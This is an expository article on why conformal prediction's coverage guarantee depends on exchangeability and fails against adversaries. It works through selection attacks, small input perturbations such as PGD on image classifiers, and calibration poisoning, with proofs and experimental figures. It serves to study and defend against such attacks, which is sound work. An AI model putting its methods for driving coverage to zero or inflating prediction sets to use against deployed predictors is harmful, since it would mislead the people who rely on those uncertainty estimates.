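# Why exchangeability-based conformal coverage offers no protection against adversaries

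## What does conformal prediction promise, and over which random draws?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing the uncertainty of a model's predictions. It gives the user a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90 percent. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form of the method in 1998. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which needs less computation and is now the most widely used version. Conformal prediction works with any model, including a neural network, which explains much of its appeal in fields like medical diagnosis, where wrong answers can do harm. However, the guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, and someone who wants the predictor to fail can break that condition.

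### Building a prediction set

For each image x, a trained image classifier outputs a probability for every possible label y. These probabilities are positive and add up to one, but they may not match real frequencies. A network can repeatedly put 0.99 on wrong labels. Split conformal prediction uses fresh data to measure how far off the network tends to be, without changing the network. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a four-step recipe.

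1. Choose a nonconformity score S(x, y), a number that is higher the worse label y fits input x according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to y.
2. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. This is the calibration set. Compute the score of the true label for each example.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the miscoverage level, the error rate the user is willing to allow, and the brackets mean rounding up.
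4. For a new input x, put every label that scores at most q into the prediction set C(x).

Suppose q is 0.75. The prediction set then includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives a photograph 0.55 for "fox squirrel", 0.30 for "grey squirrel" and splits the remaining 0.15 among other labels, the set contains both squirrels. If it gives one label 0.97, the set contains only that label. If no label reaches 0.25, the set is empty and counts as a miss.

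The calibration examples have to be fresh because models fit their training data too closely. Scores on the training examples would be lower than scores on new cases, which would make the threshold too low. The calibration set also has to be large enough. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine calibration examples, the position used in step 3 is past the end of the list of scores. By convention q is then infinite and the set contains every label.

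### Why the true label lands in the set

Random examples are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution have this property, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an exchangeable pair of binary variables that fits neither description. The pair equals (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the value of one is informative about the other, so exchangeability is weaker than independence. Conformal prediction needs exchangeability to hold for n+1 examples, the n in the calibration set plus the test example. Given all n+1 without their order, each is equally likely to be the test example.

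The coverage proof relies almost entirely on this symmetry. Here S₁, …, Sₙ are the calibration scores, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the test case's true label.

1. The true label is in the prediction set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. This is the rule for entering the set, applied to the one label that matters.
2. The score function was final before calibration began, and the same function produces all n+1 scores. If the examples are exchangeable, the scores are too.
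3. Sort all n+1 scores, and assume for now that there are no ties. By exchangeability the test score is equally likely to take any of the ranks 1, 2, …, n+1, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1).
4. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The test score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n+1 is k or lower. This has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage probability. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1).

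With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The test score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among them, and 90 of those places are below the threshold, so coverage is exactly 90 percent. The "+1" in the formula counts the test case itself, which matters in small samples. With ten calibration examples, the obvious choice of the ninth smallest score would cover only 9 times in 11, or 82 percent. The formula gives the tenth, which covers 10 times in 11.

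### What is random in "90 percent coverage"

The probability in the theorem is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the test case. If we drew 99 calibration examples, computed q, drew a single test case, recorded a hit or a miss, and repeated this many times with new calibration data each round, about 90 percent of the rounds would be hits.

Hardly anyone uses a predictor this way. A hospital would calibrate once and keep the threshold for months, and its coverage over that time depends on the calibration set it drew. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how far that coverage can differ from the target ("inductive" is an older name for "split"). If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, the coverage for a fixed calibration set follows a known distribution. In the example with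 n = 99, it is Beta(90, 10), a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

If we replace each score with the fraction of the population that scores lower, the 99 calibration scores become 99 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the 90th smallest is the coverage the user will get. This coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, so about 46 percent of calibration sets give less than 90 percent coverage, and about 6 percent give less than 85 percent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise distinguishes the mean of this distribution, which is all the standard guarantee controls, from its lower tail, which determines how often a user gets a bad calibration sample.

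More calibration data narrows the spread in coverage. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage typically falls between 88 and 92 percent, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 for most purposes. A user can also reduce the risk of low coverage by choosing a more conservative threshold. In the running example, taking the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90 percent coverage for about 94 percent of calibration sets, but makes the prediction sets larger. These results require independent draws. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage over calibration sets, but it does not keep the coverage for any particular set close to that average.

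Estimating coverage on a finite test set adds further noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. With 99 calibration examples and 100 test cases, its standard deviation is about 4.2 percentage points. A single run with 86 percent coverage against a 90 percent target is therefore no reason to suspect an attack, but 40 percent is too low for this noise to explain.

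### Averages over people, and sets that are too big to use

The test case is one of the two random draws, so the guarantee also averages over inputs, which is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the same probability for one given input or group of inputs, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats it as a stronger requirement that users have to check separately. Marginal coverage can hold even when coverage is zero for some group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90 percent group A and 10 percent group B. A predictor whose sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B has 90 percent marginal coverage, so it satisfies a 90 percent guarantee. Vovk gives a milder example, in which a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5 percent errs on 10 percent of men and on no women. He remarks that both groups could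 object to the 5 percent figure.

If the user can name the groups beforehand, calibrating each group separately gives coverage within each one. Coverage for every single input is much harder to achieve, and in general no method does so with prediction sets small enough to be useful.

Coverage and set size are separate properties. A set that contains every label always covers. Vovk distinguishes validity, which means that coverage reaches the stated level, from efficiency, which means that the sets are small. If the nonconformity scores were pure random noise, each label would enter the set with a probability of about 0.9, so a classifier with a thousand labels would return around 900 of them per image. The coverage theorem would still hold, as it would for a rule that ignores the input and returns every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. A coverage figure is therefore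 close to worthless without the average set size. An attacker may target either coverage or set size, since a predictor that always returns 900 of the thousand labels is practically useless.

### What the theorem does without

The coverage proof does not require the model to be accurate, or even sensible, because a bad model only makes the prediction sets larger. The user does not need to know the distribution of the data or assume that it is smooth or bell-shaped, and the bound holds for every sample size n. Conformal prediction can therefore be used with a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse.

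This generality makes the result easy to overread. The abstract by Angelopoulos and Bates describes guarantees that hold "even without distributional assumptions or model assumptions". Their formal theorem does assume that the calibration examples and the test case are independent draws from one distribution, and a remark in the appendix relaxes this to exchangeability. These statements are consistent because "distribution-free" has a narrow technical meaning. The data can come from any distribution, and the user need not know which, but the calibration examples and the test case must come from the same one. Someone who remembers the theorem as "any model, any data" could easily conclude that it also covers any input, which has not been proved.

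### Where an attacker can act

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, by how much and when, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. "Robust" has no definite meaning without a threat model, because a defence against tiny changes to an image may be useless against someone who edits the calibration labels.

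A split conformal predictor offers an attacker three openings.

The simplest attack is a selection attack, in which the attacker alters nothing and chooses test inputs on which the predictor already fails. Against the predictor that never covers group B, the attacker would only need to submit members of group B.

An adversary can also change the test input, or the context in which the model reads it, after calibration. This is called evasion. For images, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a common version of this threat model, in which the attacker adds noise to a test image to push coverage below 1 − α. The noise can move the image by a distance of at most r, the perturbation budget. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies an adversary who leaves the input unchanged and attacks the communication channel instead, so a check on the input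 alone would find nothing. Both kinds of attack affect the scores. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that once exchangeability fails, the calibration scores may not have the same distribution as the test scores, and a threshold that suited the calibration scores can be quite wrong at test time.

The attacker's remaining target is the calibration set. Calibration poisoning alters its features or labels to move the threshold, q. Lowering q makes the prediction sets too small, so they miss true labels, while raising it makes them too large. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes poisoning as an attack on training, but the calibration set should be listed separately because it determines the one threshold applied to every future case.

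Knowledge of the system can strengthen any of these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Various gray-box cases fall in between. For a conformal predictor, full knowledge would include the model, the score function, the calibration data and the value of q. An attacker who knows q knows exactly how high the true label's score must be for the set to exclude that label.

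## Why does the promise say nothing about an input that someone chose?

An adversary replaces the random draw of the test case with a choice. The argument that this removes the protection goes as follows.

1. The coverage theorem bounds an average, namely the probability that the set contains the true label when chance picks the test case.
2. An average of 1 − α is compatible with total failure on a collection of cases whose probability is α.
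3. An adversary decides which cases arrive, and can take all of them from that collection.
4. Coverage on the cases that arrive can therefore be zero while the theorem remains true.

The predictor that always covers group A and never covers group B is an example of the second step.

Once a predictor's threshold is fixed, and if its sets are constructed without randomness, every labelled case is either a hit or a miss. If its long-run coverage is 90 percent, the misses therefore have a total probability of 10 percent, however good the model and the score function are. Covering every case would usually require sets too large to use.

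### The selection attack

Suppose an attacker runs 10,000 natural photographs through an image classifier with 90 percent coverage, and the prediction sets miss the true label on 1,000 of them. If the attacker submits only those 1,000, coverage on the submitted photographs is 0 percent.

The attacker has not changed any pixels, and each photograph is one the user could have received on an ordinary day, so a check for tampering would find nothing. The attacker needs to know the true labels and see the prediction sets, or have a good guess at both, and has to try about ten candidates for every miss. Raising the target to 99 percent coverage makes the search longer, but the same 10,000 photographs still yield about 100 misses, and coverage on those is zero.

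Cruder knowledge can be enough to lower coverage. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested conformal predictors on PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80 percent of the species account for only 11 percent of the images. With one network and a score based on the probability of the true label, overall coverage was 89.9 percent, against a target of 90 percent. However, coverage was below the target for 74 percent of species, and average coverage with each species counted equally was only 46 percent. Someone who submitted every species equally often would therefore have cut coverage roughly in half without looking at any prediction sets.

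Another score, called adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the probabilities of the labels that the model ranks above a given label, plus some or all of that label's own probability. On the same network, APS raised the species average to 74 percent, but the sets grew from 1.6 labels to 12.4 on average, and to 98 when each species counted equally. Across the three networks and three scores in this test, between 43 and 74 percent of species fell below the target.

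ImageNet-A is the standard image benchmark closest to a selection attack. Its curators collected 7,500 natural photographs that people can identify but a ResNet-50, a widely used older network, misclassifies. Kasa and Taylor calibrated predictors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that coverage fell below the 90 percent target on ImageNet-A and every other shifted test set they tried, even though the prediction sets became larger. But in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested 17 newer vision models under shifts that included ImageNet-A and found that APS kept its marginal coverage by returning larger sets.

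The newer result is encouraging for hard photographs but is weak evidence about attackers. The curators of ImageNet-A chose photographs that one older network's first guess got wrong, not ones that the prediction sets of the models Fillioux and colleagues tested would miss. A predictor with 90 percent coverage built on a newer model still misses about one natural case in ten, and an attacker who selects inputs to defeat that predictor would choose those cases.

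### The step of the proof that fails

The rank argument works only if every rank of the test score is equally likely. In the running example with 99 calibration examples, this gives a 90 percent probability of a rank of 90 or lower. In a selection attack, every submitted case scores above the threshold, so its rank is always between 91 and 100, and the probability of a rank of 90 or lower is 0 instead of 90 percent.

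The claim about the ranks is false, but the rest of the procedure works as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same failure for ordinary changes in a population, where the test score no longer behaves like a draw from the pooled scores, so an unweighted threshold cannot be expected to give the right coverage.

If the change in distribution is known, weighted ranks can replace the uniform ones. Suppose the calibration examples come from a distribution P and the test case comes independently from a distribution Q. Given the n+1 examples without their order, the chance that a particular one is the test case is proportional to how common that example is under Q relative to P, rather than always 1/(n+1). A user who knows this ratio can weight the calibration scores by it and recover the full 1 − α coverage, as long as Q only produces cases that P could also produce.

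If 10 percent of natural inputs are hard and an attacker sends only hard ones, the likelihood ratio between the attacker's inputs and natural ones is 10 for hard inputs and 0 for easy ones. The corrected threshold would therefore depend only on the hard calibration examples. This correction works if the user knows about the shift. Users can often estimate demographic shifts from data, but an attacker has no reason to disclose the ratio and can change it the next day.

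### How an average hides the attack

Most systems under attack also serve ordinary users. If an attacker controls a share p of the traffic, and coverage on that share is c, then

overall coverage = (1 − p)(1 − α) + pc.

With α = 0.1, p = 0.1 and c = 0, this gives overall coverage of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Coverage is 90 percent for ordinary users and zero for the attacker's cases, but the overall figure suggests only a moderately bad predictor.

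Smaller attacks are harder to detect. An attacker who controls 4.4 percent of the traffic and evades the predictor every time lowers coverage from 90 percent to about 86 percent, but a small test can easily show 86 percent by chance. If the calibration set happened to give 92 percent coverage on natural cases, such an attacker with 2 percent of the traffic would leave the average at the advertised 90 percent. Measuring coverage also requires true labels, which in many applications arrive late or never.

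*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* reports a case of this kind, in which coverage collapses on the attacked subgroup while the marginal figure looks healthy.

### Would conditional coverage help?

One remedy would be to require 90 percent coverage at every input, so that an attacker gains nothing by choosing one input over another. Angelopoulos and colleagues confirm that this would protect against a change in the distribution of inputs, provided the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

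Coverage that holds for each input would not stop an attacker who also knows something about the label that isn't in the input. An applicant for health insurance may know of an illness that the form has no question about. Coverage of 90 percent among people who give the same answers is still an average over those people, and those who choose to apply may be the ones whose prediction sets miss the true label.

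No useful method can provide coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved this for numerical outcomes such as blood pressure. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for methods that reach 1 − α coverage at almost every input, for every possible distribution, from a finite sample of independent draws. The prediction sets of such a method have infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero on its own. Any exact value of a continuous measurement has probability zero, and any particular large photograph comes close, since the same one almost never turns up twice by chance.

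For classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that under the same conditions the prediction set must include each label with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.1, the sets are on average no smaller than those from a rule that ignores the input and returns every label nine times out of ten. Their proof constructs a case that the method cannot rule out.

1. Take any input x that has probability zero under the real distribution P, and any label y, however absurd it is for x.
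2. Define a second distribution P′ that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P.
3. Under P′, the label is certain to be y whenever the input is x. The method promises coverage for every distribution, including P′, so it must put y in C(x) with probability at least 1 − α.
4. A sample of n draws from P′ contains the planted pair with probability at most nε. Otherwise it looks just like a sample from P. Under P, the method must therefore put y in C(x) with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
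5. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability under P is at least 1 − α.

With 1,000 examples and ε equal to one in a million, nε is 0.001. The planted pair would almost never appear in the data, yet the method has to allow for it. The same reasoning applies to every label at every such input, for every P that has such inputs. Even a user whose data are smooth and well behaved gets uninformative sets, because the guarantee must also hold for distributions that are not.

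Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, give an intuition for this result. When inputs are continuous, the calibration inputs almost surely all differ from the test input, so they carry no information about how the label varies at that point. A method has to rely on other inputs, and without assumptions nothing guarantees that those inputs resemble the test input.

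### Weaker versions of conditional coverage

An input can belong to a large group even if it never occurs twice, so one could ask for coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Barber and colleagues show that ordinary conformal prediction achieves this if it is run at a higher coverage level. For example, running it at 99.5 percent guarantees 95 percent coverage in every group of at least 10 percent. Misses then have a total probability of at most 0.5 percent, so even if all of them fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 5 percent. The higher level makes the intervals much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. An attacker who can see the prediction sets would still select from the remaining 0.5 percent of cases, which the sets miss.

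Calibrating each group separately also works when the groups are labels. A separate threshold for each plant species would protect against someone who deliberately submits rare species, as long as each species had enough calibration examples. Within a species, however, coverage is still an average over photographs, and an attacker can choose which photograph to submit.

Lee and Ren treat the error rate as a function of the input and control its overall size, giving more weight to high error rates. In a simplified version of their idea, a method keeps the average of the squared error rate at or below α². A region where the predictor always fails has an error rate of 1, so its probability can be at most α². For α = 0.1, that is 1 percent, whereas marginal coverage allows 10 percent. The actual method averages the error rate under various weightings of the inputs and keeps that average small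 for most weightings in a chosen class. This is useful for patients who arrive by chance, but an attacker would look for the exceptions.

Ordinary conditional coverage fixes the input but still averages over calibration sets, while an attacker who acts after calibration faces one particular set. Lee and Ren therefore define a stricter error rate that fixes the input, the training data and the calibration data, and leaves only the label random. In many classification tasks the label isn't random either, since a clear photograph of a fox squirrel has one correct label. The predictor then either covers that photograph or it doesn't. For such tasks, defeating the selection attack by keeping this error rate at or below 10 percent for every input would require 100 percent coverage.

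### How much coverage a departure from exchangeability can cost

Exchangeability can fail slightly or completely, and a slight failure should reduce coverage only a little. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

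Let Z be the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the test case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the test case and the i-th calibration example swapped. For vanilla conformal prediction, the bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) Σ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over i = 1, …, n. If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, every distance is zero, and the formula gives the usual guarantee. If the examples are independent, and the i-th calibration example and the test case have distributions at distance dᵢ, then d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ².

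Without an adversary, coverage often falls only moderately. Barber and colleagues applied conformal prediction with a 90 percent target to two and a half years of Australian electricity data, in which the noise level changed over time. Coverage was 85.2 percent, and it rose to 89.9 percent when they shuffled the data to restore exchangeability. They also used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 US presidential vote in counties outside it, and coverage with a standard regression fell to 74 percent. Drift can also raise coverage if later cases happen to be easier, and in general nobody can tell in advance whether it will raise or lower coverage, whereas an attacker can choose inputs to lower it.

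The selection attack lies at a distance of d = 0.9 from natural traffic, because the predictor misses natural cases with probability 0.1 and the attacker's cases with probability 1, and no other event has a larger difference in probability. At this distance, 2d − d² is 0.99. With 99 calibration examples, the bound then allows coverage to fall by about 98 percentage points, which is more than the 90 points it starts with.

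Barber and colleagues also mention a simpler bound, in which the loss of coverage is at most the distance between the actual sequence and any exchangeable sequence. We can compare the attacked sequence with the same calibration set followed by a natural case. With 99 calibration examples and no tied scores, the probability that a natural case is missed averages exactly 0.1 across calibration sets, so the distance between the two sequences is 0.9. Coverage is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the selection attack reaches that limit. The comparison holds even if the attacker's choice depends on the calibration data, as it can when the attacker observes the deployed predictor and chooses after the threshold is set.

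*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) sharpens the analysis by replacing total variation with a smaller distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Total variation compares the probabilities of all events, but coverage depends only on whether a score is at or below a threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares only events of this kind, and is the largest difference, over all values t, between the probabilities that a calibration score and the test score are at most t. If all the scores are independent and continuous, and the calibration scores share one distribution, coverage is at least 1 − α minus this distance.

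The improvement can be large. Paul and Kuchibhotla give an example in which the calibration scores are fixed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, while the test score is uniform on the same range. The total variation distance between each calibration score and the test score is 1, so the older bound for independent scores is useless. They show that with a slightly modified threshold, the coverage loss is at most 3/(2n).

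Against a selection attack, however, the sharper bound gives no more protection than the simple one. If the attacker submits only cases from the worst-scoring tenth of the population, 90 percent of natural scores fall below the cut-off for that tenth and none of the attacker's do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is therefore 0.9, and the bound again allows zero coverage. Because the result assumes independence, this attacker has to choose cases without seeing the threshold, which makes the attack less accurate. With 99 calibration examples, the threshold sometimes lands above the cut-off, and average coverage on the attacker's cases is about 12 percent. With 10,000 examples it is about 1 percent, so a larger calibration set makes this attack more effective.

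### Rare inputs and broken assumptions

Adversarial inputs matter even if they are rare in natural traffic, because that rarity only limits how often they arrive by chance, and an attacker can send them at will. In the selection attack they aren't rare, since one natural case in ten is suitable. Reducing α to 0.001 would make misses a hundred times rarer, but an attacker who can test candidates automatically would need only about a thousand tries to find each miss.

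The objection is reasonable where every error does about the same harm and attackers supply little of the traffic. If p is 0.001, overall coverage falls from 90 percent to 89.9, and someone sorting holiday photographs can ignore the difference. But an attacker may need only one miss from a malware filter, and correctly handling a million harmless files doesn't reduce the damage from that miss.

An attack does not disprove the theorem, because the theorem assumes exchangeable data and the attack breaks that assumption. But when the assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees any level of coverage, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. It is therefore a mistake to use the 90 percent figure as evidence of security in a system that accepts inputs from strangers, who control whether the assumption holds.

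A hospital can compare this month's patients with its calibration data, and if the population drifts slowly, the bound by Barber and colleagues limits the loss of coverage. But an attacker can send ordinary inputs during this check and switch afterwards. Barber and colleagues point out that if the test case comes from a new distribution with no resemblance to the earlier data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. For a system under attack, those assumptions have to concern the attacker, such as how far they can alter an input or how much of the calibration data they can corrupt.

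## How far can coverage fall when the test input is altered?

A selection attack can only use cases that the predictor already misses. An attacker who can alter the input may also create new misses with small changes. In experiments on image classifiers, changes too small to see have cut coverage from 90 percent to about 30 percent. In one experiment on network traffic, coverage fell almost to zero.

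### The evasion threat model

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, define evasion formally for conformal prediction. Events happen in this order:

1. Chance draws n calibration examples and a test case (x, y). All n+1 are exchangeable.
2. The user computes the threshold q from the calibration examples, which nobody has altered.
3. The attacker replaces x with an input x̃ from B(x), the collection of all inputs that the threat model allows. The correct label is still y.
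4. The predictor returns C(x̃), and the attacker succeeds if y is not in it.

The test case is still a random draw, so any loss of coverage comes from the alteration alone.

B(x) is usually a ball around x, which for continuous inputs such as images contains every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r, where r is the perturbation budget. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so the attacker can change every pixel by up to r.

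For binary inputs, the budget is the number of bits the attacker can change. Zargarbashi and colleagues set one limit for adding ones and another for deleting them. The distinction matters when most bits are zero. If a record marks which of 2,000 words occur in a document, and only 30 do, deleting 30 words would erase the document, while adding 30 would leave all the original words in place.

### Coverage at the old threshold

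The attack changes the true label's score from S(x, y) to S(x̃, y), but q stays where the clean data put it. Let F_clean(t) be the probability that the true label of an unaltered test case scores at most t, and let F_adv(t) be the same probability after the attack. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is at most q, so, as Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, points out,

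coverage under attack = P(S(x̃, y) ≤ q) = F_adv(q).

Without an attack, coverage is F_clean(q), or about 1 − α. If the attacker can push the true label's probability close to zero in every case, coverage falls to F_adv(q) = 0.

The conformal procedure does not limit how far coverage can fall when a test input is altered. Calibration measures how high true labels score on n unaltered inputs, but not how quickly those scores rise as the inputs are altered. Two networks could have identical calibration scores, and therefore the same q, yet one could keep all its coverage under attack while the other lost all of it.

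Li also gives an exact expression for the loss. Let G(x, y) be the largest rise in the true label's score that the attacker can achieve within the ball. An attacker who always finds the worst alteration lowers coverage by

P(q − G(x, y) < S(x, y) ≤ q).

An attack causes coverage to fail in cases where the true label's clean score is below the threshold q by less than G, the amount by which the attack can raise that score. If q = 0.70 and G = 0.30 for every case, the attacker removes the true label from the prediction set whenever its clean score was between 0.40 and 0.70. Cases that scored lower stay covered. However, G can be close to 1 for an ordinary neural network, even on images that it classifies with high confidence, so a low clean score offers little safety.

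A lower bound on coverage therefore needs information about the model that calibration does not supply. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound for the case where no allowed change to the input can raise a score by more than a known amount M. Coverage under attack is then at least the probability that a clean score is at most q − M. If 70 of 99 calibration scores are that low, the user can expect at least about 70 percent coverage. For most modern networks, nobody knows a useful value of M. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, and bounds the coverage of standard conformal prediction for every perturbation budget at once.

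### A small set with the wrong answer

Suppose a classifier has three labels, the score is one minus the label's probability, and q is 0.70. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the prediction set. The test input is a photograph of a fox squirrel.

| Label | Probability before | Score before | Probability after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox squirrel (true) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
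| Grey squirrel | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Marmot | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Before the attack, the prediction set contains "fox squirrel" and "grey squirrel". The attacker then lowers the probability of "fox squirrel" from 0.55 to 0.25, which leaves only "grey squirrel" in the set.

The set shrank here because it lost the correct label, though users normally take a smaller set as a sign of greater certainty. Set size depends on how the model spreads its probabilities, so an attack that makes the model confident in a wrong label produces a small set. A doctor who would have had reason to order another test after seeing "benign or malignant" may not order one after seeing only "benign".

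Monitoring the average set size might not reveal such an attack either. Gendler and colleagues found that vanilla prediction sets were about as large on attacked images as on clean ones.

### Two ways to ruin a prediction set

Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that an altered input can also make the prediction sets much larger while leaving coverage intact. The attacker lowers the scores of wrong labels until they are at most q, instead of raising the true label's score above q to exclude it. Coverage then stays the same or rises, so someone who monitors only coverage will see no problem. If a hospital sends every scan with more than one possible diagnosis to a specialist, this attack could give the specialists more scans than they can handle.

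How large an attack can make a prediction set depends on the score. In the squirrel example, a label needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. Probabilities add up to one, so no attack can get more than three labels in. APS, which adds up probabilities from the top of the ranking, has no such limit. If q is 0.95 and the attacker makes the network spread its probability almost evenly over 100 labels, about 95 of them enter the set.

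In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, where the attack arrives through other agents' messages, APS's coverage moved by only a few percentage points. But its sets contained an average of 4.0 of the 4 possible answers, so no answer could drop out. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses set size as its main measure for this reason. It compares several ways of training a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On clean images, all the methods with legible results had coverage near 90 percent, but their average set size ranged from 8.4 to 73.7 labels.

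### Image classifiers calibrated on clean data

Gendler and colleagues made an early measurement of vanilla conformal prediction's coverage under evasion. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and VGG-19, an image network from 2014. They calibrated on unaltered images with a 90 percent coverage target, then altered only the test images. Coverage was 90 percent on clean test images and about 30 percent on attacked ones.

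The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs full access to the network. It computes which small change to the pixels would most increase the network's error, takes a step in that direction, moves the image back within the allowed distance of the original if it has gone too far, and repeats. The allowed ℓ2 distance was 0.125, with colour values running from 0 to 1. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, each one changes by about half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

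They repeated the experiment with ResNets, another family of image networks, on three data sets. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

| Data | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 89.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 71.0% | 12.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 75.7% | 19.6% | 38.0% |

On attacked CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images, the prediction sets contained the true label about twice as often as the network's first guess was right, because a set can hold several labels. Coverage was still far below the 90 percent target. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, VGG-19's first guess was right 55 percent of the time, and its prediction sets contained the true label less often than that. This can happen because the set excludes even the top label if its probability is too low. VGG-19 is right on 93 percent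 of clean images, so a 90 percent target makes the threshold strict enough to reject some correct guesses. An attack that only lowers the network's confidence can then leave the set empty.

These figures are upper limits on worst-case coverage, since PGD may not find the most damaging change in the ball. Unlike attacks designed around the conformal procedure, it also does not use the threshold. The networks are old, but *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reported the same pattern in 2025, with the coverage of vanilla conformal prediction falling steeply as the perturbation budget grew.

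### When the calibration images are attacked too

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal predictors against much stronger attacks than Gendler's. They used APS and RAPS, a variant that penalises long lists of labels. Their attack ran PGD for 100 steps and could change every colour value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale. On a CIFAR image, this allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, about 14 times Gendler's budget. Coverage held up, which looks like the opposite of Gendler's result, but the sets grew from clean-image averages of 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100 until they contained almost every label.

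Coverage survived because Liu and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. If an attack alters every image in the same way, the altered images are still exchangeable, so the coverage theorem applies to them. The attack makes the prediction sets larger instead. When it makes a network put nearly all its probability on a wrong label, the true label's APS score is close to 1. If this happens to most calibration images, q is also close to 1, and the prediction sets include almost every label.

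Liu and colleagues describe their set-up as the same as Gendler's, but Gendler and colleagues state that they calibrated first and then attacked the test points. Gendler's results fit this description. Vanilla coverage fell to between 27 and 38 percent, but it would have stayed near 90 percent if they had attacked the calibration and test points alike.

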